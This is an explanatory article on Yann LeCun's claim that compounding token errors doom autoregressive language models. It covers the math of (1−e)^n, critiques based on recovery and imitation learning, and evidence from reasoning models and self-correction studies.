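# LeCun's argument that compounding errors doom autoregressive language models

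## The argument as LeCun stated it, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun put forward the compounding-error argument, that a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) must go wrong if it writes a long enough answer one small piece at a time. He reasoned that if each piece has a probability e of spoiling the answer, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun took this as a reason to think that models of this design cannot lead to human-level AI. The algebra is valid, but *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* and *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), among other works, question the assumptions about real models.

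### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of existing text. It can never predict that token exactly, so it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The model writes an answer the same way. Given a question, it computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then does the same for the second token, using the question plus the first token, and continues until the answer ends. Computer scientists call such a model autoregressive because its output becomes part of its input. If it draws a bad token, it computes the probabilities for every later token from text that includes the bad one.

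LeCun gave much the same account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, and had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He had also spent years promoting self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to fill in missing parts of its input, and he considered language models an impressive demonstration of it. He objected to how they generate text. He said that people mostly plan what they are going to say before they pick the words, while a language model produces one token after another without a plan.

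### From a debate about meaning to a slide

LeCun first presented the argument on 24 March 2023 at a public debate at NYU, which the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced under the title *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He spoke for "yes" with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan spoke for "no". The argument was an odd fit for the debate, because its formula has no term for the senses and would apply equally to a model with cameras that wrote its answers token by token.

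LeCun then wrote on Twitter that autoregressive models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". A diffusion process is a random movement made of many small steps, like the spread of ink in water, and here each randomly drawn token is a step. He also claimed in the thread that training can make e smaller but cannot get rid of the problem, and that a real solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. A Japanese wiki page, Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves the thread, including LeCun's remark that the slides came from his opening statement at the debate.

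By January 2024, LeCun had condensed the argument into a single slide, which he showed at the University of Washington in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). On it he writes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic, and that they are not controllable. A drawing next to the formula shows a large tree of all possible token sequences and, inside it, a smaller tree of the "correct" answers.

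The argument depends on the drawing more than it seems to. The root of the large tree is the question, each branch is a possible next token, and a path outwards from the root is an answer. An answer leaves the small tree at the first token after which no continuation can make it correct. Branches never rejoin, so an answer that has left the small tree stays outside it. The drawing doesn't allow for a correction such as "no, that was wrong, let me start again", unless answers that contain a mistake and its correction also count as correct.

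### The formula and its numbers

Suppose the chance of leaving the small tree is e at every token, whatever came before. The first token stays inside with probability 1−e. If it does, the second also stays inside with probability 1−e, so both do with probability (1−e)×(1−e). Each further token multiplies the result by 1−e again, and after n tokens:

P(correct) = (1−e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Setting (1−e)^n equal to 1/2 gives the length at which the probability of a correct answer falls to one half, n = −ln 2 / ln(1−e). For small e, this is very nearly 0.69/e.

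| e per token | Length at which P(correct) is 50% | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 tokens | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An error rate that sounds excellent for a single token can thus be far too high for a long document. To have a 90% chance of getting 10,000 tokens right (about 7,500 words, at the ratio LeCun uses in his slides), a model needs an e of about 0.00001, or one fatal token in 100,000. Halving e only doubles the length a model can reach at a given success rate. LeCun is pessimistic because e never reaches zero, so any model becomes unreliable at some length. But the formula does not determine how small e can get, and the table can just as well serve as a list of engineering targets, since cutting e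 a hundredfold increases the length a hundredfold.

The slide has the words "This diverges exponentially" under the formula. In LeCun's picture, the text diverges, drifting away from the correct answers as the random steps add up. The formula itself, (1−e)^n, converges to zero. "Exponentially" describes the probability that the answer is still correct, which falls by the same fraction with every token. In the interview, LeCun said that the probability of a nonsensical answer increases exponentially, which is imprecise. The probability of an incorrect answer is 1−(1−e)^n, which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. At e = 1%, it is 63% after 100 tokens, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. An incorrect answer also need not be nonsense. For example, a biography with one wrong date is incorrect but still mostly right.

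### What LeCun conceded, and what he did not

The January 2024 slide presents the formula as a fact about autoregressive models, without stating any assumption of independence, and adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun showed the slide again, unchanged, in a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024.

LeCun was more careful in the interview of the same month. He said that if errors are independent across tokens, which he called "a very strong assumption", the chance of staying within the correct answers falls exponentially. He did not say how much of the conclusion would hold without that assumption.

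Fridman suggested that the truth is presumably well represented in the training text, which might pull a straying answer back. LeCun disagreed, citing the curse of dimensionality, by which he meant that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. (With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens.) He said developers can collect good answers to perhaps 80% of the questions people actually ask and train the model on those. But no training covers the enormous set of remaining prompts, he said, and the model may respond to them with "complete nonsense". His examples included random strings of characters that throw a model off course and questions with a few words replaced by their equivalents in another language.

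This is a serious worry about reliability, but it does not really answer Fridman. It concerns the variety of prompts, while the formula concerns the length of an answer. A model can fail within the first ten tokens of its answer to a strange prompt, and it can write thousands of sound tokens in answer to a familiar one. The reply supports the claim that e will be large on unusual inputs. The exponent depends on a separate question, which is whether an answer that has begun to stray tends to stray further or to come back.

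### The study on the slide

The slide cites one supporting study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models on problems that break down into many small steps and have a single correct result. One task was multiplying two whole numbers of up to five digits each. Another was the logic puzzle often credited to Einstein, in which the reader must work out who owns the zebra from fifteen sentences about five houses. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) traces the puzzle to a 1962 magazine page. A third task was to pick numbers from a list so that no two are next to each other in the list and their sum is as large as possible. All three kinds of problem can be made any size, so the researchers could measure how accuracy changed as the number of steps grew.

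Accuracy fell quickly as the problems got larger. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero on larger problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4's score for four-digit numbers as 4%. On the puzzles, accuracy also fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the number of houses and attributes increased. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, the older GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on bigger ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step.

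Accuracy falls as the problems get longer, as LeCun's argument predicts, but it falls faster than a constant e would allow. Long multiplication takes nine one-digit products for two three-digit numbers and sixteen for two four-digit numbers. If 59% is the chance of getting nine steps right, a constant error rate predicts about 39% for sixteen, but GPT-4 got 4%. The number of steps alone therefore does not explain the drop. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models were largely matching patterns from their training data, which has fewer close matches for larger problems. Compounding is their second hypothesis, and they found that wrong intermediate results came more often from an earlier mistake carried forward than from a new one. However, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit products had at least one error in the working. They read this as a sign of memorised answers,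 but it is also hard to reconcile with a formula in which any error is final.

The paper also proves two results on how errors grow. The first covers steps that do not depend on each other, as when a model splits a long multiplication into n separate products and adds them up at the end. Suppose each product is wrong with probability ε. If the errors are independent, the final addition is perfect, and wrong products rarely add up to the right total, then the probability of a correct result is at most (1−ε)^n plus a small term for those rare cases. The (1−ε)^n term is LeCun's formula, with errors counted per reasoning step instead of per token.

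The second result covers a chain, in which each step works on the output of the one before, and it allows for recovery. Write s_n for the chance of being correct after n steps, and let c be the greatest chance that a step turns a wrong input into the right output. The answer is correct after step n if it was correct before and stayed so, or if it was wrong and came back:

s_n ≤ (1−ε)·s_(n−1) + c·(1−s_(n−1))

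As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c+ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.01%, success on very long chains is at most about 1%. If ε stays at 1% but c rises to 9%, success is at most about 90%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires c to be much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is this small because a step with many possible outcomes will produce the right one from a wrong input only by luck. That is reasonable for a system that continues without checking its work, but it gives no reason to expect a small c in a system that does check. The paper itself recommends adding planning modules and methods that refine a draft.

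The paper notes that both proofs apply to any high-performing estimator of such tasks, not only autoregressive models. That would include a person working carefully by hand. The proofs support the claim that unchecked errors accumulate over many steps, but they don't show whether writing token by token is to blame.

Those scores are now out of date. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), published in November, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, struggled only beyond nine digits. In a June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), sanand0 reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right in an informal check that repeated seven multiplications, of up to nine digits by nine, five times. On logic puzzles of the zebra type,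 *ZebraLogic* (2025) reported scores of 81.0% for o1 and 36.2% for the best model without such reasoning training, though scores still dropped sharply on the largest puzzles. When *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost accuracy as the numbers grew. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

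### The redesign LeCun proposed

LeCun's "major redesign" separates thinking from writing. In the interview he described a network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number. The number is zero if the answer is good and grows as the answer gets worse. He calls the network an energy-based model and its output the energy. The system would answer a question by searching for the candidate with the lowest energy.

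The system would search over abstract representations of answers rather than strings of words. It would first turn the question into an abstract representation, a long list of numbers, and use that to predict a rough representation of the answer. Because the numbers can vary smoothly, the system can calculate which small change to them would lower the energy most, make that change, and repeat. LeCun contrasts this with having a language model write many complete answers and keeping the best, which he considers hugely wasteful. A hard question can also get more rounds of improvement than an easy one, whereas an ordinary language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token. A decoder turns the answer's representation into text only once it is good enough. LeCun expected many dialogue systems to work in a similar way within a few years.

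For plans that involve action, LeCun's lectures add a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. The system uses these predictions to search for the sequence of actions that best meets its objective without breaking fixed safety limits. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at NYU to Paris, which breaks down into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport breaks down further into steps such as going to the street and hailing a taxi.

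LeCun described the decoder in his design as autoregressive, though he said it "can be very simple", so the formula would apply to it too. The design is meant to settle the content before the decoder writes the first word. The decoder then only has to put that content into words, so its e should be tiny. The quality of the answer therefore depends on the network that scores candidate answers. LeCun acknowledged that this network is hard to train, since one that sees only good answers can learn to give every answer a zero, the score for a good one. If it scores a bad answer as good, the search will settle on that answer and the decoder will write it out fluently.

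## The first replies and what the formula assumes

The first people to reply questioned whether a model that writes token by token needs LeCun's remedy, a design that would settle on an answer before writing it. In April 2023, users of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, discussed his argument under the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. The writer Gwern called LeCun "trivially wrong", arguing that "inner monologue works". An inner monologue, now usually called a chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In that reasoning, a model can write a wrong result and then correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer rises with the mistake and falls with the correction, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

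One such case refutes the claim that error never shrinks, but it doesn't show how often models recover. Gwern also acknowledged that long outputs might still diverge for some other reason.

A commenter called Razied, who had defended LeCun, accepted this for factual mistakes but moved to a stronger claim, that long outputs become less and less like the training data. A model learns from human text, but as it writes, more and more of its input is its own output. Razied's example was a chess commentary in which the model writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after it. It treats the capture as real, and its output moves further from the training data. Razied thought that a dataset of such mistakes with their corrections would have to be many times bigger than the internet.

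Razied also gave a derivation. Let p be the probabilities that govern human text and q those of the model. The entropy H is the average surprise per token, where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) measures how far q is from p, and is zero only if they are identical. On average, text from the model is then less probable as human text than real human text is, by a factor of e^(−nτ) after n tokens, where

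τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

If τ is even slightly above zero, the factor shrinks exponentially. Razied argued that τ must be positive because an imperfect model is always less certain of the next token than a perfect one, so H(q) exceeds H(p).

That last step is wrong, because a model can also be too certain. Suppose human text were a series of coin tosses with 90% heads, and a model wrote only heads. Under the human probabilities, the average surprise would be 0.325 per toss for human text and 0.105 for the model's text. τ is then −0.22, and the model's output is exponentially more probable than typical human text, even though it is a poor imitation. A weaker claim still holds, that given enough text, a reader could tell an imperfect model from a human because the model's text is either too erratic or too repetitive.

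Real models show both faults. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models of up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average surprise on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, but their uncertainty about the next token kept rising on text they had generated themselves. Larger models did little better on prose, though size helped more on programs. At the rate of improvement the researchers describe as typical for prose, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

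This is the drift Razied described, but it occurred in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Training a model to follow instructions lowers its uncertainty, as does sampling that favours likely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that both remedies make the output less diverse, and that the largest instruction-tuned models had too little uncertainty, like the model that writes only heads.

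The post's author gave Razied a different answer, that an output can be good without being a likely human text. A new proof, for example, may be valid even if it is very improbable as human text. The author wrote that "we do not care" about getting an almost identical sequence, only about each step making sense. Almost any comparison of long sequences gives an exponential factor, because it multiplies many probabilities together.

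This answers the derivation but not the worry about training. Whether a model makes sense when it continues text that no human would write is an empirical question, which Razied tested by having GPT-4 play against the chess program Stockfish. GPT-4 kept to legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, but after White's twenty-fifth move it lost track of its king and rooks and proposed three illegal replies. Razied still wrote that the previous few days had made the "doomed" verdict less convincing.

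### Independence is not the weak point

The formula can do without the independence that LeCun called a very strong assumption. Let e_t be the step error rate, the chance that the first error comes at step t given that no error has come before it. By the chain rule of probability,

P(no error in n steps) = (1−e_1) × (1−e_2) × … × (1−e_n)

This is exact however strongly the errors depend on one another, because each e_t is already conditional on the earlier steps. LeCun's (1−e)^n is the case where every e_t is the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, derive it this way, assuming that there is a single right answer and that the error rate after a correct beginning is roughly constant.

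The product's limit depends on how e_t changes as the answer gets longer. If no step is certain to fail, the product shrinks to zero when the sum e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + … grows without limit, and levels off above zero when the sum is finite.

| Step error rate e_t | No error in 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 10% divided by t | 59% | 47% | 24% |
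| 10% divided by t² | 84% | 84% | 84% |

For a model to be reliable at any length, its error rate therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough. If the error rate at step t is 10%/t, the probability of making no errors still goes to zero, but so slowly that it is 24% after a million steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a task in which nearly all the difficulty lies in one step. Several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point, only one of them reaches the goal, and the model must write out that path. In training, the model sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next point, so it can do well by following the only available connection, without learning which path to choose at the start. A Transformer and a Mamba model both failed the task. A model that guesses among five paths and then follows the connections without error succeeds one time in five, however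 long the path is. Bachmann and Nagarajan consider this failure of training a deeper problem than compounding errors. If a model's individual steps are accurate, a program that checks them and backtracks may be able to correct the answer, but it can do little if training never taught the model the crucial step.

Averaging over questions of different difficulty can also make e_t fall. Suppose half of all questions have an error rate of 1% per token and the other half 0.001%. The average is about 0.5%, which would give 0.7% success at 1,000 tokens. The actual success rate is about 49.5%, because nearly all the answers to easy questions are still correct. Answers that are still correct after many tokens are mostly to easy questions, so e_t for the whole set falls with t even though each question has a constant error rate. The chance of success on a hard question still decays exponentially at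 the same 1% per token.

### Which errors count

The formula also needs every error to be final, and this makes it hard to say what e is.

Suppose e is the rate of visible mistakes, such as false statements or wrong digits, which researchers can measure by checking samples of text. A model can correct such a mistake later in the same answer, so (1−e)^n is only the probability that the text contains no mistake anywhere, a standard that the first drafts of many good proofs would not meet.

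Suppose instead that e is the rate of unrecoverable errors only, the ones that take an answer out of LeCun's smaller tree. Errors are then final by definition, but we can no longer measure e by counting visible mistakes. LeCun's slide and interview don't show that this rate is large, or that it stays constant as an answer grows. If an answer may include corrections, the rate could be close to zero for most of the answer, because almost any mistake can still be followed by a correction and the right result. The unrecoverable error may be the token that ends the answer with the mistake still in it.

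The argument seems strongest when a reader counts every visible mistake in estimating e, then treats each one as unrecoverable. In some tasks, visible mistakes are in fact unrecoverable. A chess player cannot take back a move, and an examiner who reads only the final number will not accept a correction to its third digit. For such tasks, (1−e)^n is a fair model, as is the product of the (1−e_t) terms when the error rate varies.

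### A model with recovery

Dziri and colleagues derived an upper limit for chains of steps. Treated as an equation, it gives a two-state model in which an answer is either on track or off track after each step. They expected the chance of an answer getting back on track to be near zero. If instead an on-track answer has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and an off-track answer has a 20% chance of recovering, the long-run probability of being on track is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. Starting from 100%, the probability comes within half a percentage point of that level after ten steps and stays there however many steps follow. Without recovery, the probability after a thousand steps would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A typical thousand-step answer in this model goes wrong nine or ten times, and it is on track at the end about 95% of the time.

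The 20% is illustrative and was not measured. Using a single figure also treats recovery as equally likely however far an answer has strayed, which Razied would dispute.

Exponential decay returns if some errors are fatal. If one error in a thousand can't be repaired, an answer that is on track has a 0.001% chance per step of making a fatal error. The probability of success then halves about every 73,000 steps, compared with every 69 when all errors are final. Any constant rate of fatal errors still drives the probability of success toward zero as answers get longer, as LeCun says, but at this rate the answers have to be far longer.

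In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Brando Miranda proposes plotting a language model's success rate against length on tasks with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean. Researchers would then test whether (1−e)^n or a two-state model with recovery fits the curve better, using a constant success rate at all lengths as a baseline. Miranda reports no results yet. Researchers would also need to choose the problems carefully, because a mixture of easy and hard ones produces a curve that flattens out even if no model ever recovers from an error.

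### What imitation learning adds

Razied's worry about recovery comes from research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. Predicting the next token of human text is a form of imitation learning in which each token is an action.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that errors can compound when a system is trained to imitate an expert. If the system departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead it into situations that the expert never showed it. LeCun's assumption that the first mistake spoils every later step leads to the same kind of growth, with about T²ε/2 bad steps expected when Tε is small. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about five bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its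 own step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show quadratic growth. In one of their examples, from earlier work by Kääriäinen, a system returns to the right track only by making a second mistake. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-state model with both rates set to ε. At ε = 1%, the system spends about 475 of its first 1,000 steps off track, compared with about 47 when the recovery rate is 20%.

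Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, trains the system on situations it gets itself into:

1. Train the system on recordings of the expert.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add those answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The extra cost over the expert's then grows as uTε, where u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u is about as large as T and the growth is quadratic again. Training on the learner's own mistakes therefore helps only where recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, including a racing game, and it did better than earlier methods.

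Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, the standard objective for language models, which penalises a model more when it gives the correct token a lower probability. They assumed that the family of models includes one that matches the expert exactly. The trained model's distribution over whole sequences then differs from the expert's by at most an amount that depends on the number of example sequences and the complexity of the family, but not directly on sequence length.

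When an expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in performance does not grow with the length of the task if the whole task gets one score on a fixed scale. If each step gets its own score, the shortfall grows linearly with length. An expert who acts partly at random, as human writers do, is harder to copy. With a score for each step, the number of examples needed can then grow with the square of the length, even if the learner can consult the expert, as in DAgger.

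If the error over a whole sequence has a fixed limit, the error per step, e, must get smaller as the training sequences get longer. It is then wrong to assume a constant e for a model trained on long examples. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider copied their experts about as well over long runs as over short ones. But in the test closest to language, where a model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the model fell further short of its expert as the strings got longer. The researchers attribute this to the more complex network that longer strings require.

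*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives LeCun's argument more support. It drops the assumption that some available model matches the distribution of human writing exactly, which is hard to believe of any network. The paper proves that next-token training can then pick a model whose error over a whole sequence grows in proportion to length, up to the maximum, even though the same family contains a much better model. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token avoids this in the worst case. Other training methods can avoid it in principle, but for one simple family of models, the paper shows under a standard assumption from cryptography that no efficient algorithm removes the growth altogether. These results concern the worst case and training by imitation, and don't establish any particular language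 model's error rate or how often it corrects itself.

### Two attempts at a better formula

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun's formula fails because tokens differ in importance. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k)

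They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. That share alone makes the decay eleven times slower than LeCun's, but still exponential. If k is 9% of n, e_key is 1% and the other tokens are never wrong, the probability of a correct answer is 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000.

To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens, k, must grow more slowly than the answer's length, n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the probability falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, this part of the formula stops falling. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows this slowly, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also expect e_non, the error rate on the remaining n−k tokens, to approach zero as context builds up. It has to fall at least as fast as 1/n, or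 errors on these tokens alone will drive the probability to zero.

Their indirect evidence is weak. They point to a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, and infer that k has a ceiling. But the compression result concerns how much of the text a model needs to read, and k is the number of places where an error can ruin what it writes. A model may need only the line above to choose a minus sign, yet getting that sign wrong can still ruin the calculation. They also argue that majority voting over several answers could not help if errors compounded uniformly, but it can, because independent wrong answers tend to differ while right ones agree.

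*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defends exponential decay in a more general setting. An answer is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer is within some tolerance. A suitable measure of distance doesn't count a paraphrase as a deviation. Early deviations use up part of the tolerance and make later failure more likely, so the probability of an acceptable answer of length L is at most e^(−εL), and lower if deviations accumulate.

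The proof assumes that extending an answer never brings it closer to the reference, so later tokens never undo an error. It also assumes that, as long as the answer is acceptable, each step has a probability of at least ε of producing a mistake big enough to exceed the tolerance by itself. These are the two disputed premises of LeCun's argument, that errors are final and that the error rate does not fall to zero. The theorem states precisely what follows from them, but gives no evidence that language models satisfy them.

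The condition on later tokens is doubtful even for one of Majumdar's own examples, which measures the distance between two programs by the number of failed tests. In languages like Python, a program can define a function wrongly on line 10 and redefine it correctly on line 50. If nothing uses the function in between, the finished program passes every test. Majumdar does allow for a perfect external checker that finds a deviation and replaces the faulty text, and he proves that this can only reduce the extra decay caused by accumulated deviations. He expects such checking to work well for code, where syntax and types reveal many errors near where they occur, and badly for poetry, where a word's value may depend on lines not yet written.

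## Reasoning models, late 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, language models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They write far more tokens per question than earlier chatbots but are right more often, which LeCun's formula allows only if e is much smaller. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students in which every answer is a number. R1 scored 79.8%, o1 79.2% and GPT-4o 9.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model as R1, scored 39.2%, so the difference between those two comes from their later training.

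### How a model learns to recover

DeepSeek's method is easiest to see in R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers started from a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 separate solutions. The program rewarded a correct final answer, plus a tidy format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. Each solution then got a score relative to the other 15:

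A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for correct solutions and −0.58 for wrong ones. The algorithm makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of wrong ones less probable, while limiting how much the model can change at once. If all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the base model must succeed at least occasionally.

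The training doesn't directly reward corrections. But a solution with a wrong sign on line 5 scores below average if the error leads to a wrong answer, and as well as a flawless solution if the model notices the error on line 20 and redoes the work. Over 10,400 updates, each using 512 solutions, checking and starting again can become habits. The model practises on its own mistakes, as in DAgger, but with an answer checker in place of the expert.

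Razied thought this data would have to be many times bigger than the internet. The model generates it during training, and Guo and colleagues needed only about 800,000 examples to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its average response grew steadily longer over the same period, with reasoning that ranged from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Both accuracy and length jumped at update 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum solution length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

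A defender of the formula can reply that training reduced e. If the early responses had 500 tokens and the late ones 5,000 (round numbers, for illustration), e would have fallen from 0.37% to 0.005%. That fits the scores, but e is then the rate of unrecoverable errors, which a model can lower by repairing mistakes as well as by making fewer.

The evidence that R1-Zero corrects its own errors is suggestive but not conclusive. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "retry", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. This is weak evidence of correction because the model's responses also grew longer, and longer texts contain more of most words. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after update 8,000. But a model can write "wait"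 and then confirm a wrong result.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. When the models had to answer directly, without a chain of thought, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would take 69 turns to fall that far.

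To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when the record was fully correct, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. Very large models such as Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

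Both effects violate the independence assumption in ways that support LeCun's argument. The error rate e_t rises with length even while the answer is still correct, so the chance of an error-free answer falls faster than (1−e)^n. Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it cannot change that chance, but it can make recovery rarer, which brings a model closer to LeCun's assumption that the first error is final.

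Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy at turn 100 did not drop even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not have this effect, and prompting them to verify their answers helped only partly. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the same way, or that the models may start afresh each turn because the record leaves out their earlier reasoning. The second explanation is plausible because deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning training.

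The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number, even to a wrong total. It therefore shows that thinking can stop errors from spreading, but not that a model goes back and repairs them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four. R1 did more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432, and GPT-5 did 2,176. If the error rate were constant and the model never recovered from an error, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. The researchers note that a model could in principle do these additions in parallel, so a chain in which each step depends on the previous one would be harder.

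### Checking without outside help

To recover within a single answer, a model has to find its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested this on three chat models, none of them a reasoning model. Each attempted 500 multi-step school-level word problems. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked it to verify them and correct any errors.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Repaired on a second look | Best rate over up to three rounds | Spoiled correct answers that would cancel the second-look gain |
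|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) | 20% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 45 (27%) | 68% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) | 61% | 12.2% |

The last column follows from Li's counts. Li asked the models to recheck only their wrong solutions, but a model working alone can't single those out, so it has to recheck every solution and may spoil some correct ones. DeepSeek-Chat got 470 problems right, and rechecking would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than five of those. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer correct solutions rechecking can spoil before it does net harm.

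Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to repair than arithmetic slips. That may be true, but the sample is too small to establish it. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both weaker models.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) illustrates the danger of false alarms, reporting that existing self-correction systems can break more answers than they fix. Its own method has the model write its reasoning as separate thoughts. When the model detects an error, an outside program goes back to the last thought that passed the check and samples a new continuation. The method gave a net gain even when the model did all the checking itself.

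Reasoning models have had the training that Li's three models lacked, but they can also reason for too long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found a "sweet spot" in the length of R1's reasoning, beyond which more reasoning can lower accuracy. It also found that R1 tends to ruminate, repeatedly returning to ways of framing the problem that it has already explored.

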